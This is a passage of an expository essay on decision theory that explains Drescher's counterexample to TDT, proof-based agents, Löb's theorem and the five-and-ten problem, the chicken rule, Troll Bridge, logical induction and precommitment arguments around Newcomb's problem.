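Most people will say that a digit of π can't be downstream of anyone's decision. A commenter under Drescher's post similarly argues that if Omega tells you your answer will match the Nth digit of π, you don't get to choose the digit. If we replace "the digit is even" with "a copy of the agent, on slightly unreliable hardware, outputs A", the table and the payoffs stay the same, but FDT now needs the second graph, even though the copy's output is just as fixed as the digit, apart from hardware errors.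 In his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky admits that an agent's output is as constant as any other mathematical fact, and that changing any of them makes the model equally inconsistent.

We can often find the direction of a causal arrow between physical variables by experiment. Wet sidewalks correlate with rain. If someone wets the sidewalk on randomly chosen days, it rains no more often on those days than on others, so the arrow doesn't run from the sidewalk to the rain. If they could make it rain, the sidewalk would get wet.

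Nobody can change a digit of π. We can rewire a calculator to show the wrong product, but that changes only the display. We can give the calculator different numbers, but it then runs a different computation. We could experiment on the agent by replacing her program on randomly chosen days and watching what her copy does. If we replace only her program, the copy carries on as before, but if we replace the program on both machines, both outputs change. The result depends on whether we treat the copy as part of what we are changing, which is what we were supposed to learn from the graph.

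Logic doesn't supply a direction of dependence either. Yudkowsky contrasts it with the causal relation between earthquakes and burglar alarms. We can infer either from the other, but the earthquake causes the alarm, not the reverse. "A or B" can equally be written as "if not A, then B" or as "if not B, then A", and classical logic gives us no reason to prefer one form.

### Drescher's counterexample

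Drescher's post of February 2010 shows how TDT could go wrong without such a direction. He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if, given what we know so far, supposing various outputs for C lets us infer new facts about D's output. Under TDT, an agent who sets the output of her decision computation must also adjust everything that depends on it in this sense.

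Drescher's example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor has two modules, D and E. D is an infallible simulator that returns "true" if the agent would take only the large box on seeing $1,000,000 in it. E returns "true" if a particular digit of π is zero. The predictor picks the digit's position at random, far beyond what the agent can calculate, and tells her the position. She gives the digit a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of D and E returns "true".

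| What she would do on seeing the million | Digit not zero (90%) | Digit zero (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | Large box full | Large box empty |
| Take both boxes | Large box empty | Large box full |

The agent sees the million, so she knows that exactly one of D and E is true. If she supposes that she takes one box, D is true, and she can infer that the digit isn't zero. If she supposes that she takes both, she can infer that it is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on her decision. Under TDT, if she wants the digit to be zero badly enough, she should take both boxes to make it zero. This is a mistake, because she has no choice about the digits of π.

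She may go wrong even if she doesn't care about the digit. If she adjusts the digit to fit each choice, exactly one of D and E is true whichever she chooses, so the large box is always full. She then compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. The surgery that was supposed to make TDT leave the $1,000 behind no longer has any effect.

To show that taking both boxes is wrong, Drescher imagines many trials with different agents and different digits. The digit is zero in about 10% of the trials, whether the agents are one-boxers or two-boxers. But 90% of the one-boxers get the million, compared with 10% of the two-boxers. Dai calculated the payoffs under UDT for an agent who values a zero digit at $1 billion and takes both boxes if she finds the large one empty. By his figures, she averages about $100.9 million if she takes one box on seeing the million and about $100.1 million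 if she takes both. The digit contributes $100 million to each average, so it makes no difference to the choice.

One commenter still objected that every two-boxer who sees the million also has a zero digit, so someone who has already seen the million could apparently choose to join that group. Drescher replied that this doesn't follow if the large box would probably have been empty had she been a two-boxer. TDT needs this reply, but it assumes that her choice would have affected the box and not the digit, which the definition of dependence was supposed to establish.

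### Keeping the digit fixed

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished. One possible solution was to build a causal graph of mathematics, showing which mathematical facts make others true. Drescher doubted that such a graph was coherent, and asked what would stop it from containing loops. Another commenter observed that if the arrows represent logical entailment, the graph will usually be infinite and will be full of loops, since equivalent statements entail each other. It was also unclear what it would mean to intervene on such a graph.

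Yudkowsky preferred a different solution, which was to distinguish what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by observation. She knows that exactly one of D and E is true only because she has seen the full box. The box is a physical object that depends on both modules:

her decision → D → contents of the large box

digit of π → E → contents of the large box

When she sets her decision on this graph, the box changes and the digit doesn't, so she takes one box.

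Drescher objected that the distinction is hard to maintain. If an agent gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover and reads that it is true, she has observed a screen, but surely she has also learned some mathematics. And if the predictor has simulated the universe and tells her, as a mathematical result, that the laws of physics and the initial conditions lead to a full box, she can rely on the mathematics alone without looking at the box.

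Yudkowsky then proposed a rule that the agent's decision can control something else only if she can establish the connection between them without anyone first computing the decision. Once something has computed it, the result is a physical event, and whatever people learn by comparing that result with other facts belongs downstream of the event. Without such a rule, he noted, her decision could become "correlated" with the price of fish. If someone who knew what she would do told her that either she would take one box or fish was expensive that day, but not both, she would seem to control the fish market.

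The rule also handles a case that Yudkowsky didn't originally have in mind. Omega tells an agent that she will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma as Agent X. If Omega learned this by inspecting their programs and proving that they must agree, she should cooperate. But if X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega ran her program and compared the result, she should defect, as she would against any machine with a fixed move. Some commenters argued that she should still cooperate, because Omega's statement leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes, but this argument treats the comparison as if it gave her control over X.

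*Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, a follow-up from March 2010, describes a case where the mistake costs the agent £10. A friend, Alpha, has put either £1,000,000 or nothing in an envelope, depending on a coin toss or the parity of a distant digit of π. Omega then offers the agent £10 and truthfully says that he predicted she would refuse it if and only if the envelope contains the million. If she treats the digit as dependent on her decision, she refuses the £10 to secure a million that her refusal can't affect. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Omega's comparison gives her no control over the digit, so she takes the £10.

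A simpler repair would forbid the agent to use a physical observation to infer one logical fact from another. But another commenter under Drescher's post devised a game in which this ban reduces the agent's winnings. The agent picks a number C from 0 to 2, and a hidden calculation produces another, E. She wins 1, 10 or 100 if dividing E + C by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively. A perfect predictor has already predicted her choice, D, and a screen shows the remainder when E − D is divided by 3. If the screen shows 0, E must equal her choice, so choosing 0 would win 1, choosing 2 would win 10 and choosing 1 would win 100. By always picking the number after the one on the screen (and 0 after 2), she wins 100 whatever E is. An agent who may not use the screen to learn about E has to guess, and wins 37 on average.

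Some cases remain awkward even with the better rule. In one that Yudkowsky raised, an agent must pick red or green and learns that a simulation of her, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and was shot. If she leans towards red, she infers that green is safe, and if she leans towards green, she infers that red is. She doesn't believe that her choice affects which colour is safe, yet she can't change her choice without changing her belief about which one is. Yudkowsky said it wasn't entirely clear how to reconcile this with TDT. Drescher thought there was no puzzle, since the options are equally bad and she may as well toss a coin.

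Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc, and he could only hope that it was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher's remaining objection was that the rule is circular. The agent uses the arrows in the graph to determine which facts depend on its decision, but it must already know this to draw the arrows.

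## Can logical counterfactuals be defined without drawing the graph by hand?

Drescher objected that an agent needs to know what depends on its decision before it can draw the graph that is supposed to show this. One way around the problem is to replace the graph with a program that calculates the agent's payoff, and let the agent work out for itself what follows from each output it might return. From 2010, contributors to LessWrong and researchers at MIRI tried to make this idea exact, first with formal proofs and later with probabilities.

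### An agent that searches for proofs

*What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a LessWrong post from 2010, describes two short programs. One of them, world(), calculates a payoff, and calls the other, agent(), to find out what the agent does. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for formal proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of this form:

agent() = A implies world() = U

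When the search ends, it returns the A that goes with the largest U it has found.

In Newcomb's problem, world() calls agent() once to fill box B and again to find out which boxes the agent takes. Output 1 means one box and output 2 means both. The agent soon finds two proofs:

- agent() = 1 implies world() = $1,000,000
- agent() = 2 implies world() = $1,000

The agent returns 1. It follows from the code that the prediction depends on the agent's output, so nobody had to tell the agent this. If world() used a differently written program to make the prediction, the agent would also need to prove that the two programs give the same output, but it could then reason as before.

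The "if" part of the statement about output 2 is impossible because the agent returns 1. On the standard account of counterfactuals, every conditional like this is trivially true, which is why TDT's formula scored two-boxing at $2,002,000. The new agent avoids that result because it relies on what it can prove, and not every true conditional of this kind has a proof.

To see why, suppose the agent could also prove that output 2 leads to $2,000,000. Output 2 can't lead to two different payoffs, so the agent's axioms would imply that it doesn't return 2. It could then prove that output 2 leads to any payoff, however large, so it would return 2, contradicting its axioms. If the axioms are consistent, this can't happen, so the only payoff it can prove for output 2 is the sensible one.

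The agent can't follow this argument itself and conclude that it won't return 2, because it would first have to prove that its own axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do so. Even with complete knowledge of its code and any amount of computing time, the agent can't rule out the option it is about to reject. This partly answers the worry that a faster reasoner would have fewer options it could sensibly consider.

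A comment under the post shows why it matters that the agent uses proofs and not just true statements. Suppose world() pays 1,000 for output 1 and 5 for output 2. An "evil" source of advice tells the agent that if it returns 1 it gets 1, and if it returns 2 it gets 5. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, but the first is true only because the agent didn't return 1. So we can't identify a good source of advice about counterfactuals just by checking whether its statements turn out to be true.

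### Löb's theorem and the $5 bill

The argument that the agent chooses well depends on it finishing its search and taking the largest payoff it has proved. Other ways of using proofs are less safe. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a program that looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a higher payoff than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If the program searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems obvious that no such proof should exist.

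The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. He showed that if a formal system can prove the conditional "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the conditional looks like a harmless expression of trust in proofs.

The usual derivation relies on a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then P is true." *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) explains this kind of self-reference for a related result.

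1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S itself gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, the system can prove that P is true if it has a proof. It has therefore shown that if S has a proof, P is true.
3. That is what S says, so the system has proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, P follows from step 2.

Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If P has a proof, the program's search will find it, or another proof that favours the $5, and the program will take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10 and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true in standard logic. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The formal system can prove this from the program's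 code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the program takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a *spurious proof*. The proof contains no logical error, and P is true. Searching longer wouldn't help the program, since it goes wrong only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

The 2010 agent avoids this trap if it finds the two natural proofs, that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields $10, but these may be hard to find. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, supposes that the world has to run a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof for the $10 has to follow that calculation to the end. The spurious proof can skip it, because it only has to show that the agent never takes the $10. An agent that first tries the acts likely to have short proofs may therefore find the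 spurious proof before the natural one. If the long calculation ended in $0 instead, the same spurious reasoning could lead the agent to the right choice.

In his main example, another program advises an agent by sending it a proof. The agent checks the proof and does whatever it shows to be best. The adviser searches only for a proof that taking the $5 is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The proof is valid, so checking it doesn't protect the agent. Nesov commented that such an adviser could argue an agent into anything.

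Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays against itself, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent. But a proof that both copies cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and they do. Like the proof about the $5 bill, this one makes its own conclusion true. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which it could safely exploit. A refined version, PrudentBot, defects against that program.

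### Acting against any proof of one's own act

The best-known fix is the *chicken rule*. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act immediately.

An agent with consistent axioms never has to act on this perverse-sounding rule. If the agent proved that it won't take the $10, it would take the $10, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Because the agent's decision is a short computation, its axioms would also prove the actual result, which contradicts the first proof. So no such proof exists.

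The rule also blocks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent had a proof that the $10 leads to nothing. It can easily prove that the $10 leads to $10, and the two results together imply that it won't take the $10. The chicken rule then makes it take the $10, so it gets $10 and the spurious statement is false. A proof of the statement no longer makes it true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. (An agent that searches only up to a fixed length has to look further for proofs about its own act than for proofs about payoffs, or it could miss the combined proof.)

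The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving in advance that it won't take an option, but the consequences it assigns to an option it rejects still depend on what it can prove. The rule would also make the agent act for no good reason if its axioms were inconsistent. This seems to matter only when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in that case.

In the discussion of cousin_it's post, another contributor suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that it could never be sure what it would do. cousin_it replied with Newcomb's problem, which has two copies of the agent, one in the predictor's model and one facing the boxes. If a single random event affects both copies, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each copy has its own random event, the agent learns nothing about one copy from the other's random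 action, and must again look for logical connections. So randomness gives the right answer only if someone has already supplied the information the graph was meant to contain.

Hiding the agent's source code from its proof search leads to a similar difficulty. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* considers a version of this idea. Without the code, the search can't show that finding P would lead the agent to take the $5, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. A commenter objects that this restores a clean barrier between the agent and the world. Another proposed fix, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, drew the reply that it was basically the do operation of CDT. The do operation is enough for choosing between two bills, where only one thing in the world depends on the agent, but not for problems in which the world contains other copies of the agent.

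### Graphs and proofs compared

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein compare the proof-based approach with their graphical version of UDT. To build the graph from a detailed physical description of the world, one would have to recognise the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs, even if it is written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured.

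A method for drawing the graph must do more than recognise copies of the agent's algorithm. If the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph needs arrows to the opponent's move from both the agent's algorithm and a random variable. Other algorithms may correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and nobody has a rule for how a change to one logical node should affect them.

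Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based version avoids these steps. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the acts in turn to see whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the act leads to that outcome. It returns the first act with such a proof.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, with payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Each program first searches for a proof that cooperating leads to 3, and then for a proof that defecting does. It finds neither, because the players' moves always match. It then searches for a proof that cooperating leads to 2, finds one, and cooperates. The proof establishes that the players' moves match, so no one has to mark the programs as copies.

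This definition isn't meant as a practical algorithm. It needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, because otherwise a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. It also works only when some act provably leads to a good outcome, which excludes most situations involving chance. Even in a deterministic world, the axioms may be too weak if other agents search for proofs about what this one will do.

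The definition can also go wrong when someone uses it to evaluate a different program. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the method considers Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if this program chose High. In their longer paper, they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

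Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the problem disappears when the method evaluates *itself*. Suppose the axioms proved that the method would not return a certain act. They would then also prove that this act leads to the best outcome on the list, so the method would return either it or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. Returning the excluded act would contradict the axioms, and the other act would actually achieve the best outcome. The order of the search therefore has much the same effect as the chicken rule. The method gets the best outcome it can prove, but only because of a special feature of self-evaluation, and we would expect a general theory of logical counterfactuals to also cover the program that always returns Low.

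Even correct proofs can leave the agent worse off than a less capable opponent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this by simulating her and writes 1, since any higher number would earn nothing, so it gets $1 while she gets $9. Yudkowsky asked a related question in 2009, about which of two agents moves first in the logical order, and searching for proofs doesn't answer it.

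### Probabilities for unproved statements

An agent facing uncertain outcomes needs probabilities as well as proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the most developed method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. Its algorithm gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities over time. The statements include unsolved conjectures, the results of long computations, and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities.

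The algorithm works like a betting market. A ticket on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the statement's current probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for digits it couldn't yet calculate, a simple trader could make unlimited profits by betting against it, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. The market can also learn that two programs always give the same answer before it has calculated that answer.

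Yudkowsky had no general method for choosing the prior probabilities of logical nodes. Garrabrant and colleagues call an algorithm that meets their logical induction criterion a logical inductor. It assigns these probabilities itself and revises them in a principled way. It is much too slow for practical use, but it shows that assigning such probabilities doesn't require logical omniscience.

It does not, however, specify what would happen if a computation had a different output. The obvious approach is to condition on each act, making the value of act a the average utility given that the agent's program outputs a. This value is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't take a, and may be useless if the agent is almost certain. In market terms, a bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is called off whenever it takes the $5, so a trader who is badly wrong about the $10 loses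 nothing as long as the agent never takes it.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which even accurate probabilities mislead. An agent chooses the best action only if cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the agent normally takes the $5 bill, takes the $10 bill only when damaged, and the damage costs it $100 on average.

- Given that it takes the $5: $5
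- Given that it takes the $10: $10 − $100 = −$90

The agent takes the $5. Its figures are correct, since every version of it that takes the $10 is damaged, but taking the $10 wouldn't cause the damage. It makes the same mistake as the evidential agent who refuses the protective gum, with damaged circuits in place of the gene. So uncertainty about hardware makes conditioning possible but not reliable. According to *Embedded Agency*, uncertainty about the problem doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof that applies within that 95%.

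The agent could instead gather evidence by *exploring*, taking each act at random with some small probability. If it can't foresee when it will explore, it eventually learns that the $10 bill is worth $10. But it learns only what happens when it takes an act unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that act as a policy. *Embedded Agency* imagines an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it or might overlook a single lapse, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a settled policy of stealing.

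The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can read the agent's program but can't foresee its random choices. Suppose the agent usually takes one box and earns $1,000,000. On the rare rounds when it takes both at random, it finds box B full and earns $1,001,000. It therefore learns to take both. The predictor then leaves box B empty, and the agent earns $1,000 a round. If it now tries one box at random, it gets nothing. The agent learns from each experiment that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so exploration leads it to the same choice as causal decision theory.

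*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes changing the market so that it takes each possible act as an input and rewards traders for predicting what would follow from it. The market then gives a separate forecast for every act, so the agent doesn't have to divide by a probability near zero. Someone still has to decide which traders were right about acts the agent never took.

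### Troll Bridge

The clearest test of these proposals is Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, a LessWrong post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and taking a slower route through the stream is worth 0.

In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes the act with the highest utility it can prove, using a design that avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. It reasons as follows:

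1. Suppose I cross, even though there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing leads to something at least as good as staying, that is, to 0 or 10.
3. My axioms then prove two different results for an act that I actually take, so they are inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.

So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to −10, and it doesn't cross.

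Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

The agent also makes the wrong decision in the second version. It now assigns probabilities consistent with any proof it can find, and it follows a form of the chicken rule, under which it takes any act it gives probability zero. Otherwise it crosses only if crossing has higher expected utility than staying. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that there is a proof that crossing leads to −10. The agent's expected utility for crossing is then −10, lower than for staying, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge.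 Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing leads to −10.

An agent that was 99% sure its logic was sound ought to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × −10 = 9.8. This agent values it at −10, however confident it is. Even if being blown up had a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, the agent would give up the 10 to avoid it.

Exploration doesn't help, because the troll can also treat crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses logical induction may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. He leaves out the details of this case. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can keep crossing forever if it starts out optimistic enough.

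Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, so it must have proved that it is consistent, which means it is inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replies with an example from chess. A player considering a move shouldn't assume that she would have to be insane to make it and would therefore play badly afterwards. She can judge whether the move is insane only after working out its consequences. If she includes her insanity among those consequences, she may reject a good move only because she expects to reject it.

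Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because an inconsistency in the agent's logic, like the lesion, would both make the act more likely and cause the harm. In both problems, an agent that treats its act as an observation infers the hidden flaw from it. Demski therefore regards proof-based decision theory as close to EDT, even though its handling of Newcomb's problem had seemed to capture the idea behind TDT.

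A graph drawn by hand would handle the bridge easily. Consistency and crossing would each have an arrow to the explosion, and no arrow would run from crossing to consistency. If the agent set its output to "cross", its confidence in its logic would stay at 99%, and it would cross for an expected 9.8. But someone would have to judge that the consistency of arithmetic doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and the proof-based approach was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

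An agent needs something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but all of Demski's examples of Troll Bridge depend on a form of that rule. Eisenstat originally aimed the problem at *proof-length counterfactuals*, which use how short the relevant proofs are to determine what would follow from a false statement. Demski regards them as a generalisation of the chicken rule with the same weakness. He considers the possibility that the problem is too hard, and that every agent capable of this kind of reasoning will be vulnerable to it.

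### Proposals since Troll Bridge

In his April 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that there may be no correct procedure for finding logical counterfactuals. He compares them to subjective probabilities. Two people can reasonably give rain different probabilities, as long as each person's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1. Similarly, a wide range of counterfactual beliefs might be acceptable if they meet a few coherence conditions. The agent at the bridge could then prove that crossing leads to −10 and still give crossing a high counterfactual value. The argument from Löb's theorem would fail at that step, because a proof that crossing is bad would no longer guarantee that the agent doesn't cross.

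This makes crossing permissible, but an agent that expected an explosion might also be coherent. Likewise, one-boxers and two-boxers can keep their different beliefs about what box B would contain unless the coherence conditions are strict enough to rule out one side.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. The theorem follows from three common assumptions about a reasoner that can form sentences about its own knowledge: it knows what follows from what it knows, it knows that it knows something whenever it does, and it knows every theorem of its logic. Several standard logics of knowledge add that whatever the reasoner knows is true. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner with such a logic could prove anything, including contradictions. Standard logics of belief fail in a similar way. An agent that used one of the paper's two logics might escape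 the arguments about the $5 bill and the bridge in their present form, but it would still need a rule for what follows from an output it doesn't give.

The most recent work goes back to graphs. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes decision problems as structural equations with independent error terms, much as Yudkowsky did for the calculators. He adds a variable D for the decision theory an agent follows and a variable M for her own model of the world. Her act A then depends on both:

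- If D = EDT and M = m, then A = argmax over a of E(U | A = a; m)
- If D = CDT and M = m, then A = argmax over a of E(U(a); m)

Here U is her utility, U(a) is the utility that would result if someone set her act to a, and the m after the semicolon means that she calculates the average from her own model, which may be wrong. Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, in which an agent maximises what her model implies about her own counterfactual utility. He compares theories by how well people would do if a theory were enforced across a whole population, for example through education. Under certain assumptions, personal decision theory does best.

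The approach suits Neal's problem of a lesion that affects people's decision rule. In Sjölander's notation, one arrow would run from the lesion to D and another from D to the act. Changing D would not affect the lesion, so this graph gives no reason to avoid smoking. Neal recommends focusing the debate on this problem because it is simpler than Newcomb's.

But the variable D represents *which* rule a person follows, while the node in TDT and FDT represents what a given rule *outputs*. Setting D therefore means supposing that the person follows a different rule. This involves no contradiction, but it helps to decide which rule people should have, not which output an existing agent should give.

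Sjölander's equations impose one condition on counterfactuals, which he calls *consistency*. Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway must change nothing else. This determines what follows from the act an agent takes, but not what would follow from the acts she rejects. In a population, statisticians can learn about the acts one person rejects from other people who took them. A fixed computation never returns its rejected outputs anywhere, so there are no such cases to observe, and someone still has to write the equation for how the predictor would have responded.

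## Do agents that reason this way choose well?

Even if someone supplies a graph on which FDT gives the advice its defenders intend, critics can still say the advice is bad, because in Newcomb's problem it has people give up a sure $1,000. Defenders answer mainly that people who follow the advice end up with more money, and that a causal agent who saw the problem coming would want to be more like them. Critics doubt that this is the right comparison, and they offer other cases in which an FDT agent loses far more than $1,000.

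### Binding oneself in advance

A causal agent would gladly sign a contract to take only box B, provided it bound her before the predictor's forecast, but she would see no point in one that made her avoid gum. Evidential agents would also like to bind themselves in some cases. In a problem that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, researchers give each participant one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other an unconscious desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000. The participants then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When she makes her choice, the evidential agent compares:

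- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She eats chocolate. But if she had committed to a flavor before drinking anything, her commitment would not have been evidence about which soda she would get, so she would have compared $500,000 for chocolate with $501,000 for vanilla and committed to vanilla. An agent who follows TDT takes one box and eats vanilla, and would have committed to both beforehand.

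Yudkowsky put the two problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them would take one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate at first. He admits that four people are too few to show much. But their answers don't fit Nozick's suggestion that people give some weight to both causal and evidential considerations. The same amounts of money are at stake in both problems, so anyone who gives evidence enough weight to take one box should also choose chocolate.

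A causal theorist can deny that wanting to commit shows any inconsistency, because an early commitment causes the predictor to fill the box and a late decision does not. Yudkowsky replies that people who take one box get the million whether they committed last week or decided in front of the boxes. The causal theorist will say that only those who committed early caused the predictor to fill the box, so the two sides still disagree about whether to judge a decision by what it causes or by what people who make it receive.

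### Rebuilding oneself

An agent who can rewrite her own program can commit to taking only box B without a contract. Suppose a causal agent expects a predictor to examine her next week. If she leaves her program alone, she will take both boxes and get $1,000. If she adds an exception for Newcomb's problem, the change will cause the predictor to fill box B, and she will get $1,000,000. So by causal reasoning she should make the change, unless she values that reasoning for its own sake more than the money.

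Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria. For each choice, Gloria works out what people who make it receive, and she then makes the choice with the best result. Reena, a causal agent who can keep resolutions, may not know which problem is coming, but she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do in any problem of this kind. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena turns herself into Gloria by making this resolution.

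That seems too strong. Reena changes because she expects the change to affect how predictors treat her, and it can't affect a predictor who examined her last year. By her own reasoning, she should still plan to take both boxes if she meets that one. Soares and Fallenstein's stock-trading agent behaves this way when a researcher predicts it from a copy of its original code. So a causal agent would imitate a timeless agent only towards predictors who study her after the change. That still covers a large class of problems, and causal theorists have to explain why following their theory of rational choice would lead people to replace it.

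### Problems in which only the choice matters

An agent may want a different decision procedure even when her present one is good. Suppose a superintelligence can read your thoughts and will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. If you could rewrite yourself to choose that way, you should, but this doesn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Yudkowsky therefore wants to count poor results against an agent only in fair problems.

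His test is whether a problem is *decision-determined*. In such a problem, the mechanism that produces the payoffs can respond to which choice the agent makes in a decision she really faces, but to no other fact about her, such as her genes, her name or the way she reasons. The mechanism can involve chance, but everyone who makes the same choice must face the same odds. *Action-determined* is a stricter condition, under which the mechanism responds only to acts the agent has already performed.

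| Problem | What the payoffs depend on | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Buying ice cream | The act, once she has performed it | Action-determined, so also decision-determined |
| Newcomb's problem | The choice, including a forecast of it | Decision-determined only |
| Chewing gum | The choice and a gene | Neither |
| The alphabet threat | How she reaches the choice | Neither |

Past results can't show which type a problem is. If everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, B might still work better for people with a certain genotype, none of whom happened to try it. The payoffs would then depend on genotype, even though they appear from the records to depend only on the choice. The payoffs in Nozick's original problem don't depend only on the choice either, because his predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a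 coin.

No agent does better than a causal agent on action-determined problems. On decision-determined problems in general, no agent who understands the problem does better than Gloria. This follows from the definitions, since a given choice has the same expected payoff for every agent and Gloria picks the choice with the highest one. Yudkowsky intends TDT to make the same choices as Gloria on these problems.

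The definitions don't show that decision-determined problems are fair. One might object that decisions are meant to bring about good effects through acts. A predictor who responds to the decision itself would then be as irrelevant to rationality as one who pays people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the driver wants only to be paid and doesn't care how anyone reasons. People do read each other's faces, and he argues that even a 0.01% dependence on what someone is disposed to do would make the causal calculation slightly wrong. With the usual payoffs, such a weak dependence wouldn't change anyone's choice in Newcomb's problem, but it could change how much money someone puts into a risky deal.

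He concedes that a real driver wouldn't satisfy his definition. Some people blush more easily than others, and some wrongly believe they will pay. The outcome then depends partly on things other than the choice, so Gloria's guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

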